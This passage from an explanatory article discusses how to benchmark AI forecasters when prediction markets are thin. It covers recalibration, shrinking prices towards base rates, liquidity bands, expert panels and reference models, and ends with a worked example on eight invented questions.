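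The correction does not transfer well. Le's model predicted poorly when it estimated the slope for a topic left out of the fit, and slopes also vary within topics. Kalshi's political prices one to three hours before closing had a slope of 0.93, which looks nearly calibrated, but the slope was 1.81 for Electoral College contracts and 1.08 for contracts on the Trump administration. Le also excluded markets with fewer than ten trades, so the correction doesn't cover the thinnest ones.

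Recalibration corrects a consistent bias but can magnify random error. Suppose a thin political market stands at 35% when the best probability is 45%. Applying Kalshi's slope of 1.83 for contracts two days to a week from closing turns 35% into 24%, which increases the error from 10 points to 21. Since roughly half the variation in Le's slopes was estimation noise, an evaluator might apply only half the measured correction. The evaluator should fit the correction to markets that resolved before the test began.

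#### Shrinking towards a base rate

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. Averaging it with a thin price helps when their errors are independent. If the price has an average squared error of v and the base rate has one of u, the best weight on the price is

u / (u + v).

If the best probability is equally likely to be anywhere inside the spread s, then v is s²/12. If the base rate is typically off by 15 points, u is 0.0225. The formula then gives the price a weight of 75% when the spread is 30 cents, 92% when it is 15 cents and 99.9% when it is two cents, so it barely changes prices in liquid markets.

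Averaging the price with a base rate fails when the price has moved for a good reason. After a minister announces a resignation, averaging pulls the baseline back towards a historical resignation rate that the news has made irrelevant. The base rate also depends on how people write questions. Political contracts resolved yes 40% of the time on Kalshi and 31% on Polymarket, so an evaluator needs a narrower class of events than "politics".

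#### Weights and liquidity bands

Giving liquid questions more weight keeps every question in the test but makes the sample effectively smaller. If ten of 100 questions count ten times as much as the rest, the result is about as precise as one from 33 equally weighted questions. Weighting by dollars can let one election dominate the score, and fake volume can distort the weights.

Reporting the edge separately for liquid and thin questions avoids choosing weights but makes each estimate less precise. Splitting a ForecastBench round of 250 market questions into three equal bands leaves about 83 in each. Given the noise in the superforecasters' edge, each band's 95% interval would extend about 0.014 either side of the estimate, even if all the questions had resolved and were independent. Evaluators should set the boundaries before seeing the results, since trying several would give a model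 several chances to look good. The bands will also contain different topics, so liquidity may not be the cause of a gap between them.

### Baselines that need no market

#### Expert panels

Metaculus' *FutureEval* benchmark (2026) compares AI forecasters with paid experts, called Pros, and with the site's ordinary users. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked ten Pros to forecast 99 of the 297 questions in its bot tournament and hid their answers from the bots. It then compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. The bots scored −1.25 on a scale where 0 is a tie, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

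The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots lost by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and won by 3.5 on numerical ones, though there were only 21 numerical questions. A benchmark with only yes/no questions might therefore not show the same near tie.

If ten experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 99 questions, they will work nearly 250 hours in total. AI forecasts are much cheaper. Metaculus surveyed bot makers in fall 2025 and found that the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half of winners. At $1.40 per question, running one bot on the 297 spring questions would cost about $416.

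Superforecasters face the same limits of time and money. Good Judgment says that ForecastBench averaged about eight superforecasters per question in 2024, while Good Judgment's own smallest commercial jobs typically use at least 16. On 76 market questions from that round, the median superforecaster answer scored 0.074 and the market price scored 0.097. The median answer in a survey of the general public, with about 49 responses per question, scored 0.104. The public came close to the market, but both groups were given the market price with the questions, so neither was an independent check on it. A panel meant to replace a thin market's price should make its forecasts without seeing that price.

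Metaculus's community forecast, which combines its users' answers, is cheaper than a panel but becomes less useful as models improve. Metaculus tuned a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by rewarding agreement with the community. The tuned prompt agreed more closely with the community but did worse than the original in a live tournament, scoring 2.76 per question against 4.71.

#### Fixed reference models

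A fixed AI model can serve as a reference on any question, however thin the trading. Metaculus runs major models with the same simple prompt and usually the same news search service. It compares them by differences in logarithmic scores and sets GPT-4o's skill at 0. On this scale, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.5, while Alexander put the Pros at 36.

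Liquidity does not affect the reference model's error, although the topic may. The model's forecasts get worse as its training data age, so Metaculus counts only those made within a year of a model's first forecast. A reference also becomes easier to beat over time. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Beating such a bot helps track progress, but it doesn't show that a forecaster is good by current standards.

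#### Base rates and generated questions

The simplest baseline is a constant forecast at the base rate, which can make raw scores interpretable on questions without a market. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to draft 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 survived automated checks and the removal of duplicates. About 29% of those resolved yes. Metaculus's yes/no questions have historically resolved yes about 30% of the time, so an evaluator could have chosen a constant forecast of 30% in advance. That forecast would have scored 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which is 35% better, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, which is 13% better.

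An overall base rate is a weak baseline because a forecaster can beat it by recognising which events are obviously unlikely. Bosse and colleagues note that when a large institution announces a plan and the question asks whether it will happen within three months, the answer is almost always no. Using the base rate for that kind of question would make the baseline harder to beat. For elections, a poll-based model can serve as the baseline, as FiveThirtyEight's did for the 2024 House races.

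### A procedure with a worked example

An evaluator could combine these pieces as follows.

1. Choose the questions for their usefulness, then look for markets on them. Keep questions that have no market.
2. Fix the forecast dates and scoring rules in advance. When each forecast is made, record the bid, the ask, the depth and the time of the last trade.
3. Call a market liquid if its spread is at most five cents and at least 1,000 contracts are on offer within five cents of the midpoint on each side. Call every other market thin.
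4. Collect a base rate for every question, and forecasts from a panel that cannot see the prices. If there is no money for a panel, use a fixed reference model.
5. Use the midpoint as the baseline in liquid markets, and shrink it towards the base rate in thin ones. If there is no live quote, use only the panel, the reference model or the base rate.
6. Wait until every deadline has passed, then report Brier scores and edges separately for liquid markets, thin markets and questions without a market. Calculate the intervals by grouping questions that depend on the same event.

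The table applies these rules to eight invented questions. Questions A to D have liquid markets, and E to H have thin ones.

| Question | Bid and ask | Midpoint | Base rate | Panel | AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1 |
| B | 0.11, 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C | 0.44, 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1 |
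| E | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0 |
| F | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1 |
| G | 0.05, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0 |
| H | 0.45, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |

The thin markets have 30-cent spreads. If the base rate is typically off by 15 points, the formula gives the midpoint a weight of 75%. For question E, the repaired price is 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.29. In the liquid markets, the midpoint is unchanged.

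| Questions | AI's edge over the midpoint | AI's edge over the repaired price | AI's edge over the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four liquid | −0.034 | −0.034 | −0.047 |
| Four thin | +0.075 | +0.038 | −0.019 |
| All eight | +0.020 | +0.002 | −0.033 |

A single comparison with midpoints would give the AI an edge of +0.020, close to that of the leading system on ForecastBench, but all of that edge comes from the thin markets. Repairing the prices in those markets halves the edge there and leaves almost none overall. The panel beats the AI in both groups of markets.

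The liquid questions also provide a check on the panel. Its Brier score on them was 0.082, better than the midpoint's 0.095, so it is a reasonable standard for questions where prices are poor. If the panel had done much worse than liquid prices, beating it on the thin questions would be weak evidence of skill.

Eight outcomes are far too few to support any of these conclusions in a real test. If questions F and H had resolved the other way, the AI's edge over the thin midpoints would have been −0.025 instead of +0.075. An evaluator with a small question set should publish the individual forecasts, prices and spreads along with the averages, so others can add their own questions to the sample.
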